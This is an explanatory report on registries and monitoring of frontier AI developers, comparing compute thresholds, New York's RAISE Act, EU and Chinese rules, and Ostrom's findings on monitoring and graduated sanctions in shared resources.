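# Monitoring and enforcing registries of AI compute and licensed model access

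## What registries of AI compute, models and licensed access are

A registry is an official or jointly run record in which a particular group of people must enter facts about themselves or their products and keep them correct. Governments keep registries of companies, medicines, pesticides, chemicals and radioactive sources. Several governments have recently begun registries for artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have proposed more detailed designs for registries of the largest models. Without a registry, officials know little more than what developers choose to publish.

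An AI registry can list developers, models, hardware and permitted users. Developers are the firms that train models, and their entries can include their owners and a contact person. Entries for models can include the computing power used to develop each one. Hardware covers specialised chips, the clusters that link them and the data centres that house them. Permitted users are people allowed to run jobs on a shared computing cluster or to use a model that its developer withholds from the public. The registrant is whoever must make an entry, and the monitor is whoever checks it.

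Even a thin record is useful. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a firm must name an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf when it incorporates, and serving papers on that agent is how a lawsuit or public enforcement action begins. The paper's example of a thick record is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must state which of these it holds, who has access to them and how it secures them. Inspectors then verify this information, and officials run background checks on key staff. AI registries so far are much closer to the company register.

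### Registration, notification, licensing and certification

A duty to register requires the registrant to file facts with a registrar, who records them, and the registrant may carry on. Notification is a lighter requirement to send a message when an event occurs, such as an accident or the crossing of a threshold, with no standing entry to maintain afterwards. A licence is permission that an applicant needs before starting, and an official can refuse it or later take it away. Certification means that somebody, often an outside auditor or a testing laboratory, vouches that a product or a firm meets a written standard.

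One law can combine several of these duties. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. Substances of high concern also need authorisation, which is a form of licence.

Names are therefore a poor guide. An arrangement is a licence, whatever the statute calls it, if an official may refuse a complete and truthful filing.

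Some proposals fall between registration and licensing. In autumn 2025 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most compute-intensive models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has the model. The bill makes release conditional on taking part in the testing programme, which is much stricter than registration but weaker than requiring models to pass the tests.

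### Training compute, FLOP and thresholds

Most laws and proposals aimed at the largest models use training compute to decide who must file. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while the speed of a chip or cluster is the number of operations it performs per second, which engineers write as FLOP/s and sometimes, confusingly, as FLOPs.

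The amount of compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, if 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and do useful work at 40 per cent of that speed, together they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They reach 10^26 operations after 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. With 100,000 such chips, the same training run takes about 29 days.

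A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. New York and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both set it at 10^26 operations, and the European Union sets it at 10^25. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it from the chips it uses and how long they run, before anyone has tested the model, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. McKernon and colleagues would rather sort models by capability, but they use compute as a stand-in because tests of dangerous capabilities were not good enough when they wrote.

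Compute also becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time. By some estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months as developers find more efficient methods. If that trend holds, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when the law passed would need only 10^25 about 27 to 30 months later, since a tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings. A fixed threshold would then begin to miss models as capable as the ones that prompted it.

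Someone therefore has to be able to change the threshold. McKernon and colleagues want it revised continually. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which seems slow for a quantity that changes this fast.

### The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose

Their design is for a national registry of models, which a government agency would run itself with little outsourcing. A model would qualify by meeting any one of four tests:

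- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers that take part when the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, for a model that works mainly with data from a high-risk field or demonstrably makes dangerous work there easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cybersecurity, and the ability of a model to copy and improve itself.

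The thresholds are set so that no model released before January 2024 would have to register. The tests overlap only partly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a model with 10^11 active parameters trained on 10^14 tokens would use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold but meets the data test.

The entry starts with the developer's legal name, trade names, registration number, address and an emergency contact. The developer then gives the model's size, correct to within 10 per cent, and its training compute, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model), to within 10 per cent of an independent assessment. The compute margin can be checked only if someone makes that assessment. For training data, the developer reports the amount, to within 5 per cent, and selects the types from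 a list (text, labelled images of people, genetic data and so on), but need not say where the data came from or who holds the copyright.

The description of a model's architecture should let an expert distinguish the model from similar ones without being able to copy it. The developer already has most of the other information: which parts of the model are open to the public, how the developer protects the weights, what the model is for, the results of any safety tests the developer chose to run, and how it monitors for misuse after release.

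The registry would hold less detail about hardware. McKernon and colleagues advise against recording where data centres are or exactly what they contain, because such a list would help saboteurs and spies, and governments do lose data. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records. They would ask for the total capacity of the clusters in FLOP/s and the name of any cloud provider and, with less conviction, for the number and make of the chips. The drawback is that the registry would lack detailed hardware records, which would be one obvious thing to check a declared compute figure against.

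McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before the public gets access to it. Other industries often start earlier. US regulators record new drugs before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear plants at the design stage. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it in testing. They choose the later date because early entries would be less accurate and because developers train many models that they never release. A firm could therefore build a very capable model, use it only inside the company and never register it. They treat earlier registration as a long-term aim that would need far more government infrastructure.

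After that, the developer would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The US Department of Commerce had just proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would keep firms under constant administrative pressure and give officials little extra information. Yearly updates, though, would leave entries out of date for months.

Related models could share one entry as a family, so that developers don't have to file for every variant. Developers would make a full new submission only when a version exceeds the family's previous maximum size, compute or data by 20 per cent, or does markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability. A model that appears more than two years after the first registration would have to start a new family (elsewhere the same proposal gives three years as an example). Every member of a family would have to meet the requirements for its most capable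 member, so that developers gain nothing by putting all their models in one family.

The public could look up whether a given model has an entry, but only approved officials could read the entry.

McKernon and colleagues favour a register over a licence because they think licences work in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know which precautions reduce them. In 2024 neither safety tests for AI nor security standards for AI laboratories were that mature, so a licensing office would have enforced rules whose effects nobody could predict. Licensing also costs regulators and companies more and would slow releases. Their case is also partly tactical, since companies would fight a licence harder than a register. A register would build up the staff and knowledge that a later licensing scheme would need.

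I find the core argument persuasive about timing, but it gives no reason to reject licences once good tests exist, and the paper says a registry could become the platform for them.

 

The proposal is also closer to a licence than its label suggests, because a developer would need to register a model before selling it. Releasing an unregistered model would be unlawful. The main means of enforcement would be a ban on business customers using unregistered models, with fines as a second measure. The scheme is still a register because no official would judge the contents of a complete filing.

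### The registers that governments have set up

New York State opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register, the day the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. They register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

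The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires only large frontier developers to register. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a large one is a developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer below that revenue threshold must still publish a report on its model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to register.

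The act also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, and the Empire AI consortium, which runs a shared computing cluster for research in the state. Companies that only use, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Renting out chips for someone else's training run therefore does not by itself require a cloud company to register.

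Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a developer to file its names, its principal address and New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the preceding five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change materially. Registrants share the scheme's running costs, and developers that fail to file face penalties.

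Training compute is missing from that list. The scheme depends on whether a model has passed 10^26 operations, yet the statute does not itself require the developer to enter the figure, or even to name the model. The National Law Review advises firms to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions and why they think they are or are not covered. That is sensible advice, but it leaves the figure in the developer's own files. DIGIT could require the figure, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office prescribes the form.

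The section is also worded like a licence, since no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement and has paid its share. But it sets no standard that an applicant could fail, so a complete and truthful filing should be enough. New York goes further than McKernon and colleagues in one respect, by applying the duty to development as well as release. Large developers must also send DIGIT regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

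The public will see a list of the developers that have filed. The statute withholds their contact details but does not specify whether the list should include the owners' names. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, but again no compute figure. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

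Other states have adopted parts of this. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California's law requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, and an Illinois law that starts in 2027 adds independent compliance audits, which are closer to certification.

Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission of each general-purpose model whose training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must include the information that shows the model meets the threshold, so the regulator learns about the model's training compute, which New York's statute does not guarantee. The provider may argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models that do pose systemic risk, while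 protecting trade secrets.

A separate EU database covers "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their use, such as in education, policing or critical infrastructure, rather than by compute. McKernon and colleagues regard it as mainly a contact directory.

China registers services under its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and later rules on synthetic content and generative AI, which apply to providers whose products can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, such a provider files its name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. They interpret the purpose as managing public opinion and preventing social disruption, which would explain why registration does not depend on compute.

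Generative AI services open to the public face a stricter procedure. They must undergo a security assessment before launch, and regulators can hold back a filing. The procedure is therefore a licence in substance, although the Chinese term translates as "filing". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of services that complete the process and had counted 346 by the end of March 2025.

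The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that covered both models and hardware. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports that covered plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

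The table sets these arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Who files | What they file | With whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues (proposal, 2024) | Developers of models that meet any of four tests | A full model entry, including training compute | A national government agency | Whether a given model has an entry |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Names, offices, owners, contacts; compute only if the office asks | DIGIT | A list of developers that have filed |
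| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | A notice showing that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses | Contact details and basic facts about the system | EU database | Most entries; those on policing and migration stay closed |
| China | Providers of services that can shape public opinion | Name, field of application, self-assessment; a security assessment for generative services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Lists of completed filings |
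| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security measures, test results; cluster location and power | Department of Commerce | No public register |

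## What studies of shared resources show about monitoring and sanctions

Keeping a truthful register entry is a burden for a firm, and a false one is tempting if nobody checks. Much of what researchers know about how groups handle that temptation comes from studies of places such as villages that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, compared many of these places and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

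### Ostrom's principles

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, a term she uses in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) for resources that are hard to keep people from using and where whatever one person takes is no longer available to anyone else. A fishery is a common-pool resource. A radio broadcast is also hard to keep people from using, but it doesn't qualify because one listener takes nothing from another.

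In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that a shared resource of this kind is doomed. A herder who adds a cow to a common pasture gets all the extra milk and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding cows. On that view, only private ownership or outside coercion can save the pasture. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone, whereas real commons usually have members and rules. Her 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*, listed eight principles that long-lasting commons tended to share.

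Three of them bear directly on enforcement:

- **Monitoring.** Monitors "actively audit" both the state of the resource and the behaviour of the "appropriators", Ostrom's word for the people who take from it. The monitors are appropriators themselves or are accountable to them.
- **Graduated sanctions.** Appropriators who break the rules are likely to receive penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other appropriators impose these penalties, or officials accountable to them, or both.
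- **Conflict resolution.** Appropriators and their officials have rapid access to cheap local forums for settling disputes with one another.

The other five call for clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, a way for most people affected by the rules to help change them, governments that leave users free to organise, and, in large systems, nested layers of organisation.

One of the book's cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families there owned their fields privately but shared the high summer pasture. The anthropologist Robert Netting did fieldwork there in 1970 and 1971 and drew on local records going back 350 years, according to Global Geneva's *Törbel*. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows up to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. Villagers counted the cows at the start of the season, because each family's share of the summer's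 cheese depended on how many it had sent. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half of each fine. The cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect their officials.

Counting the cows took little extra work because the village already needed the count to divide the cheese. Families also had little reason to cheat, since one that understated its herd lost cheese and one that sent too many cows risked a fine. An AI developer has no such incentive to declare its full training compute, because a higher figure brings it more duties and no benefit.

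### What the field studies found

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 later studies relevant to the principles. From the more detailed ones they took 77 cases of communities managing a resource. For each case, they recorded whether the community had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present, absent or not clearly described. The table gives their counts for five principles, with the monitoring principle split into two rows. An effect size of 0 means no association with success, and 1 means a perfect association.

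| Arrangement | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are at work | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Cheap, rapid dispute settlement | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
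| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

Accountable monitors were more strongly associated with success than anything else the review tested. Two forests in Nepal suggest why. In Jylachitti, households hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the forest's users did not supervise them. Overharvesting was becoming a problem in Dhulkhel by the end of the study.

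Graduated sanctions did less well, and seven of the 20 communities that had them failed. Part of the reason may be that written penalties are not always enforced. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

The coders found usable information on graduated sanctions in only 36 of the 77 cases, and where their impression differed from the original researcher's, they followed the researcher. Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them slightly more than studies that openly tested them, though the difference could be chance. This is some evidence against the concern that researchers who were looking for the principles found them wherever a commons was thriving.

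A bigger worry is that poor conditions may lead to monitoring, rather than result from it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with a guard were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards after a forest has deteriorated. With AI registries, regulators may likewise inspect most often the firms that already worry them, and a simple comparison would then make inspection look useless.

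Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005), in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, tested enforcement against other explanations of success. Their data came from an international programme that used the same research protocols everywhere and covered 178 groups of forest users. They asked how regularly each group monitored its members and punished rule-breakers: never, occasionally, seasonally or all year round. They then compared groups with similar levels of "social capital", which they measured by how much members cooperated in the forest.

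The conference version by Gibson and colleagues gives the counts for 138 groups. Among those with little social capital, 16 of the 26 that regularly enforced their rules reported a good trend in their forest, compared with 19 of the 60 that enforced them sporadically. Among groups with plenty of social capital, 14 of the 24 regular enforcers reported a good trend, compared with 6 of the 28 sporadic ones, so trust and cooperation apparently did not remove the need to check compliance.

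The evidence that enforcement helps is weakest for groups with meetings and officials. Among these groups, 30 of the 46 regular enforcers reported good forests, as did 14 of the 25 sporadic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. These groups are also the closest counterparts in the data to a public registry or a university cluster, which always has officials. The users judged the condition of their own forests, and when the researchers put all the factors into one regression, with 71 groups, none was statistically significant. However, Chhatre and Agrawal's *Forest commons and local enforcement* (2008), which used data from nine countries, found a strong link between local enforcement and forest regeneration after allowing for group size, commercial value and several other factors, though it calls the relationship complex.

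Historical records give less support to graduated sanctions. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) studied the surviving rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, chosen because they had lasted at least 180 years. Graduated penalties made up about 7 per cent of sanctions in the Netherlands, 1 per cent in Spain and practically none in England. In 1621, for example, the Dutch common of Exel fined members six stuivers for each sheep over their quota, doubled the fine for a second offence and left the penalty for a third to be decided.

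Many rules had no penalty. Fewer than half carried one in the Netherlands and Spain, where users largely governed themselves, compared with 79 per cent in England, where manorial courts had more control. De Moor and colleagues suspect that people who had helped to write a rule needed less threat of punishment to follow it. Their archives record only formal penalties, so they would not show informal warnings from neighbours before a first fine. Every common in the sample survived for a long time, so the study can show that graduated penalties were not necessary for survival, but not whether they would have saved commons that collapsed.

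### What the experiments add

Laboratory experiments can identify cause and effect because the researcher decides who gets which rules. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups of students draw on a simulated common resource that each could profit from overusing. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly, and others could only pay a fee to fine another player. A third set talked once and could then fine one another in later rounds.

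Fines without discussion left groups worse off than having neither. Groups with no fines or discussion earned about 21 per cent of the best possible return from the resource. Fines alone raised that to 37 per cent, but subtracting the fines and fees left only 9 per cent. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt a system of fines reached 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after those costs. They rarely had to use the fines, because they had already agreed on what counted as taking too much.

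In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared graduated penalties, which depend on a player's record of past offences, with strict ones. They also varied whether players chose the system or had it imposed on them. Graduated penalties sustained cooperation better in the long term. They found only partial evidence that choosing the system helps.

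This is more consistent with De Moor and colleagues' archival evidence than it first appears. Graduated penalties can work better than strict ones when a group relies on formal punishment, even if many groups manage mostly without it. In both kinds of study, though, rule-breakers belong to the same group as the people they harm.

### Four premises for applying this to AI

The argument for carrying these findings over to AI registries can be set out like this:

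1. The users depend on the resource and expect to go on needing it.
2. The people whom cheating harms do the monitoring, or the monitors answer to them.
3. Violations are small, repeated and reversible.
4. The users help to make the rules.
5. So the arrangements that protect a pasture should also keep an AI registry honest.

The strength of the argument depends on the registry, for example on whether it covers a computing cluster that several universities share for research or a country's frontier developers, as McKernon and colleagues propose.

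Ostrom thought users would monitor a resource only if they had a long-term stake in it. In *Institutions should facilitate local forest governance*, an article from the forestry research centre CIFOR, she reports that officially designating a forest as a park had no measurable benefit for vegetation, whereas groups with secure rights to harvest were more likely to keep watch. Researchers who cannot afford their own chips have that kind of stake in a shared cluster, at least until they graduate or change jobs. A cluster isn't strictly a common-pool resource, since its operator can exclude people by closing their accounts. It also recovers from overuse faster than a forest, because someone who hogs the processors today makes colleagues wait but doesn't reduce next month's capacity. Both differences make a cluster easier to govern.

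Frontier developers share the public's tolerance of their industry, which they could all lose after a disaster at one company. They don't share a physical resource, since each owns or rents its own chips and one firm's false registry entry doesn't use up anyone else's. Each firm has a real stake in the industry's standing, but a firm that cuts corners keeps all the savings and bears only part of the damage. Hardin's herder has the same incentive to add cows to a shared pasture, and developers have not yet agreed on limits like a cap on the size of the herd.

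When someone cheats on a shared computing cluster, other users' jobs wait longer in the queue. Those users can leave most of the monitoring to the operator, because the scheduling software already has to record who used which processors, just as villagers in Törbel had to count their cows to share out the cheese. Whether the operator answers to the users depends on how the cluster is designed, and a users' committee with some power over the operator would help hold it accountable.

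*Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) associates community enforcement with small groups whose members can observe one another accurately. A compute cluster may have thousands of users, but its logs compensate for the group's size by making usage easier to observe. There are few frontier developers, but none can see into a rival's data centre. Rivals have a good motive to report a firm that understates its compute, since it avoids costs that honest firms bear, but they will seldom have solid evidence.

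Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not in the register and cannot observe the training run. This is the most serious obstacle to applying the findings on shared resources to AI, because it undoes the principle with the best evidence, that monitors should be accountable to the people who use the resource. Applied literally to AI, that principle would build in regulatory capture by making the regulator accountable to the developers it inspects.

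In a village, the people who use a shared resource are mostly the same people harmed by its misuse, so the field studies cannot settle which group a monitor should answer to. Evidence from the Nepalese forests suggests it should be the people harmed, because guards did better where those who stood to lose the timber could supervise them. For a national register, that means answering to the public through the legislature, the courts and published results. Who pays matters less than it did in Jylachitti, because New York's registrants also cover the cost of their scheme but are not the people it is meant to protect.

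A village could also punish a negligent monitor. In 1704 the Dutch common of Raalterwoold set a fine of two gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting turf on its protected marshes, and four times as much for sworn members who failed to report an offence. This kind of penalty can be used in other settings because it works even when the monitor has no stake in the resource.

De Moor and colleagues' archives contain what amounts to a registration requirement with graduated sanctions. A by-law of the common of Coevorden, which survives in a copy of 1617, barred anyone from putting out horses or cattle until an appointed smith had branded and registered them. The fine for a first offence was one daalder. An owner who did not comply within eight days owed another daalder, and after a further refusal the common confiscated the animals.

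A mild first penalty gives the monitor a chance to find out whether an offender was careless or dishonest, at the risk of one more offence. That risk is small with an unbranded horse, since the animal is in plain view and the commoners can still seize it. It is also small for most misconduct on a computing cluster. Someone who asks for more processors than a job needs can get a warning, then a lower place in the queue. But if a user runs something dangerous to outsiders, the operator should stop it the first time.

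Penalties that rise with each repeat offence suit minor breaches of a frontier register, such as late statements and out-of-date contacts, but not a developer that hides a training run to avoid safety duties, because the first offence may do the damage. Outsiders cannot easily see such a run, and once the weights have leaked, confiscation achieves little because the copies remain.

Firms in New York would also have few opportunities to repeat an offence. Exel counted its sheep every year, so a persistent cheat could reach the third penalty in two years. New York requires a routine renewal only every two years, so a firm whose only offences were missed renewals would take four years to get from its first offence to its third. A regulator that relies on graduated sanctions would need to check more often, or it would learn little about a firm before the stakes became high.

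Cluster users can set sensible rules for how long a job may run or how to share capacity before a conference deadline, because they will live with the result and know things about their own work that a distant administrator doesn't. Frontier developers also know more than officials about how training runs work, which is a good reason to consult them.

Laboratory experiments in which players choose the penalties are a poor reason to let AI developers choose theirs. Players who choose weak penalties lose their own money when the resource runs down, but developers who secure weak penalties pass much of the risk to outsiders. Even within villages, critics cited by Cox and colleagues found cases of formal participation that powerful locals or outside officials controlled in practice. Ostrom's wording gives a say to people affected by the rules, but a national register also needs to give one to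 people who would be harmed if there were no rules.

The first three premises mostly hold on a pooled cluster, and the operator can arrange the fourth. For a national register of frontier developers, the premises hold well enough for routine paperwork but fail for the violations that matter most, which are the reason for setting up such a register.

### Garrido-Merchán's case for an AI commons

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) thinks that Ostrom's framework extends to AI. He divides the resources behind AI into five layers: data, compute, models, energy, and the shared tests and tools for evaluating models. He crosses these with Ostrom's eight principles to make a grid of 40 cells, then places existing institutions in it according to what they share and how they govern it. For example, a group of hospitals that trains a model together without pooling patient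 records scores well on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice but poorly on graduated sanctions.

Garrido-Merchán argues that a resource need only be "subtractable" in some respect that matters for governance, meaning that careless use or neglect can degrade it. This answers the objection that many shared AI resources are not scarce, since copying a dataset or a set of weights leaves the original intact. The labour needed to document a dataset, check where it came from and defend its licence is limited. A benchmark, or standard test, loses its value once its questions leak into training data and nobody replaces them.

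This definition fits shared datasets and benchmarks, which communities maintain. But it is very broad, since almost anything that needs upkeep would qualify. It also omits the difficulty of keeping people out, which is half of Ostrom's starting point. Many villages in the field studies needed monitoring because a fence was impractical.

Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that a commons is hardest to sustain at the compute layer, the one that matters most to the registries discussed here. Chips are scarce, and they are easy to meter and to deny to people, so exclusion is the default. He rates public computing programmes as strong on monitoring and weak on collective choice. That supports using the framework to improve a pooled cluster, where it identifies a specific problem, the users' lack of a say.

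He also points out that enforcement can be built into technical design. Whoever controls access to a model can narrow or withdraw it directly, without first having to collect a fine. Villages rarely had such a precise tool. This control makes graduated sanctions more practical for licensed model access than for a register of developers who hold the weights themselves.

His definition does not cover a national register, however. He defines a commons-governed institution as one that pools a resource under rules that its community sets, and contrasts this with private control and "top-down statutory command". A law that compels developers to file statements is such a command. Even if the paper is right about data cooperatives and research clusters, it does not support applying Ostrom's principles to New York's register or the one that McKernon and colleagues want.

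*From Firms to Computation* (2025), an earlier attempt at the same extension, is more abstract. It treats the principles as ways to change which behaviour is rewarded, so that cooperation within a group spreads and destructive competition declines. This reasonably explains why monitoring and sanctions might work among AI firms, but it assumes that the group's boundary is already in the right place. If the group excludes the public, firms could cooperate well with one another in ways that harm the public.

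Garrido-Merchán says the principle of nested layers scales a local AI commons into an ecosystem. Of the principles Cox and colleagues tested, this one had the weakest association with success and was the only one that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A national register would have to work at the scale for which the village studies provide the least evidence.

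## Who could do the monitoring

A national register needs monitors with better access than a neighbour has, because nobody can count a company's computing operations from the road as a villager in Törbel could count the cows on the pasture. The candidates are state agencies, companies that rent out chips, private auditors, evaluators who work inside laboratories, rival developers, and employees or members of the public who report what they know. A monitor needs to see what developers are doing, have the power to make them produce records or stop, and have enough skilled people to use that access and power. None of the candidates has all three today.

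To compare them, suppose a software company with revenue of $2 billion a year and some engineers in New York decides to train its first very large model and does not register anywhere. It rents 100,000 chips like those described earlier, which together perform 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29 days. The run will last 87 days and reach 3 × 10^26 operations.

Once New York's act is in force, the company breaks it on the first day of the run, because the duty to register applies from the start of any run meant to pass the threshold. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it applies here because the engineers work in New York. If the company had done all its work in Texas, it would have no duties under the act until the model reached New Yorkers. If it plans to sell the model in the European Union, it must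 also notify the Commission.

### State agencies

DIGIT, New York's new office, gets most of its information from developers that have already identified themselves. They send it a statement of names and owners, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents. The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows DIGIT to write further reporting rules and, after notice and a hearing, to fine a company that fails to file or files false information. The act itself gives the office no right to enter a data centre, demand usage logs or test a model.

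State attorneys general can demand information, subpoena documents and compel testimony before they sue anyone, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains. On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still looking for lawyers late that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

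DIGIT is also just starting. In September 2026, the governor announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department of Financial Services staff who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more full-time staff would follow.

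Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York's state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team. The state had not said how many people the office would employ. At an assumed $200,000 a person, $10.4 million would pay 52 people for a year, but part of the money will go to the computer systems.

California gave the equivalent job to its Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Jones Walker says New York's financial regulator is known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. That should help with late filings and unreported incidents, but less clearly with reading the logs of a training run.

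New York hopes to get some of that expertise from a new research centre at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers, the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. It has $55 million in funding, with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state, according to the State University of New York, or SUNY (2026). However, the RAISE Act doesn't mention the centre or give its researchers a right of access to anything. They may not even be able to read the confidential summaries on internal use, because DIGIT must restrict those to authorised personnel and would have to decide whether university staff qualify.

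In the example, then, DIGIT would probably learn of the run from a newspaper, or when a company missing from its list releases a model. By then the training could be over. The office could start proceedings over the missing statement and refer the matter to the attorney general, who could demand the records.

In October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill that would strengthen both offices. The RAISE Act 2.0 would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that the bill covers developers that spend more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so a rich company without a public product would no longer be left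 out.

The new definition might still not cover the software company in the example. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the company's run would cost about $420 million, so the definition would apply only if it spent well over half a billion dollars more on such models within three years.

The European Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and fine providers of general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative if it learns of one that its provider has not reported. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model; New York has no comparable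 panel.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists. New York is unlikely to have a team that large soon, but the AI Office also has more to do, including policy work and supervising some AI systems as well as models. Its powers are also hard to use against a company it doesn't know about, because it cannot ask for documents about a training run until somebody gives it reason to suspect that the run took place.

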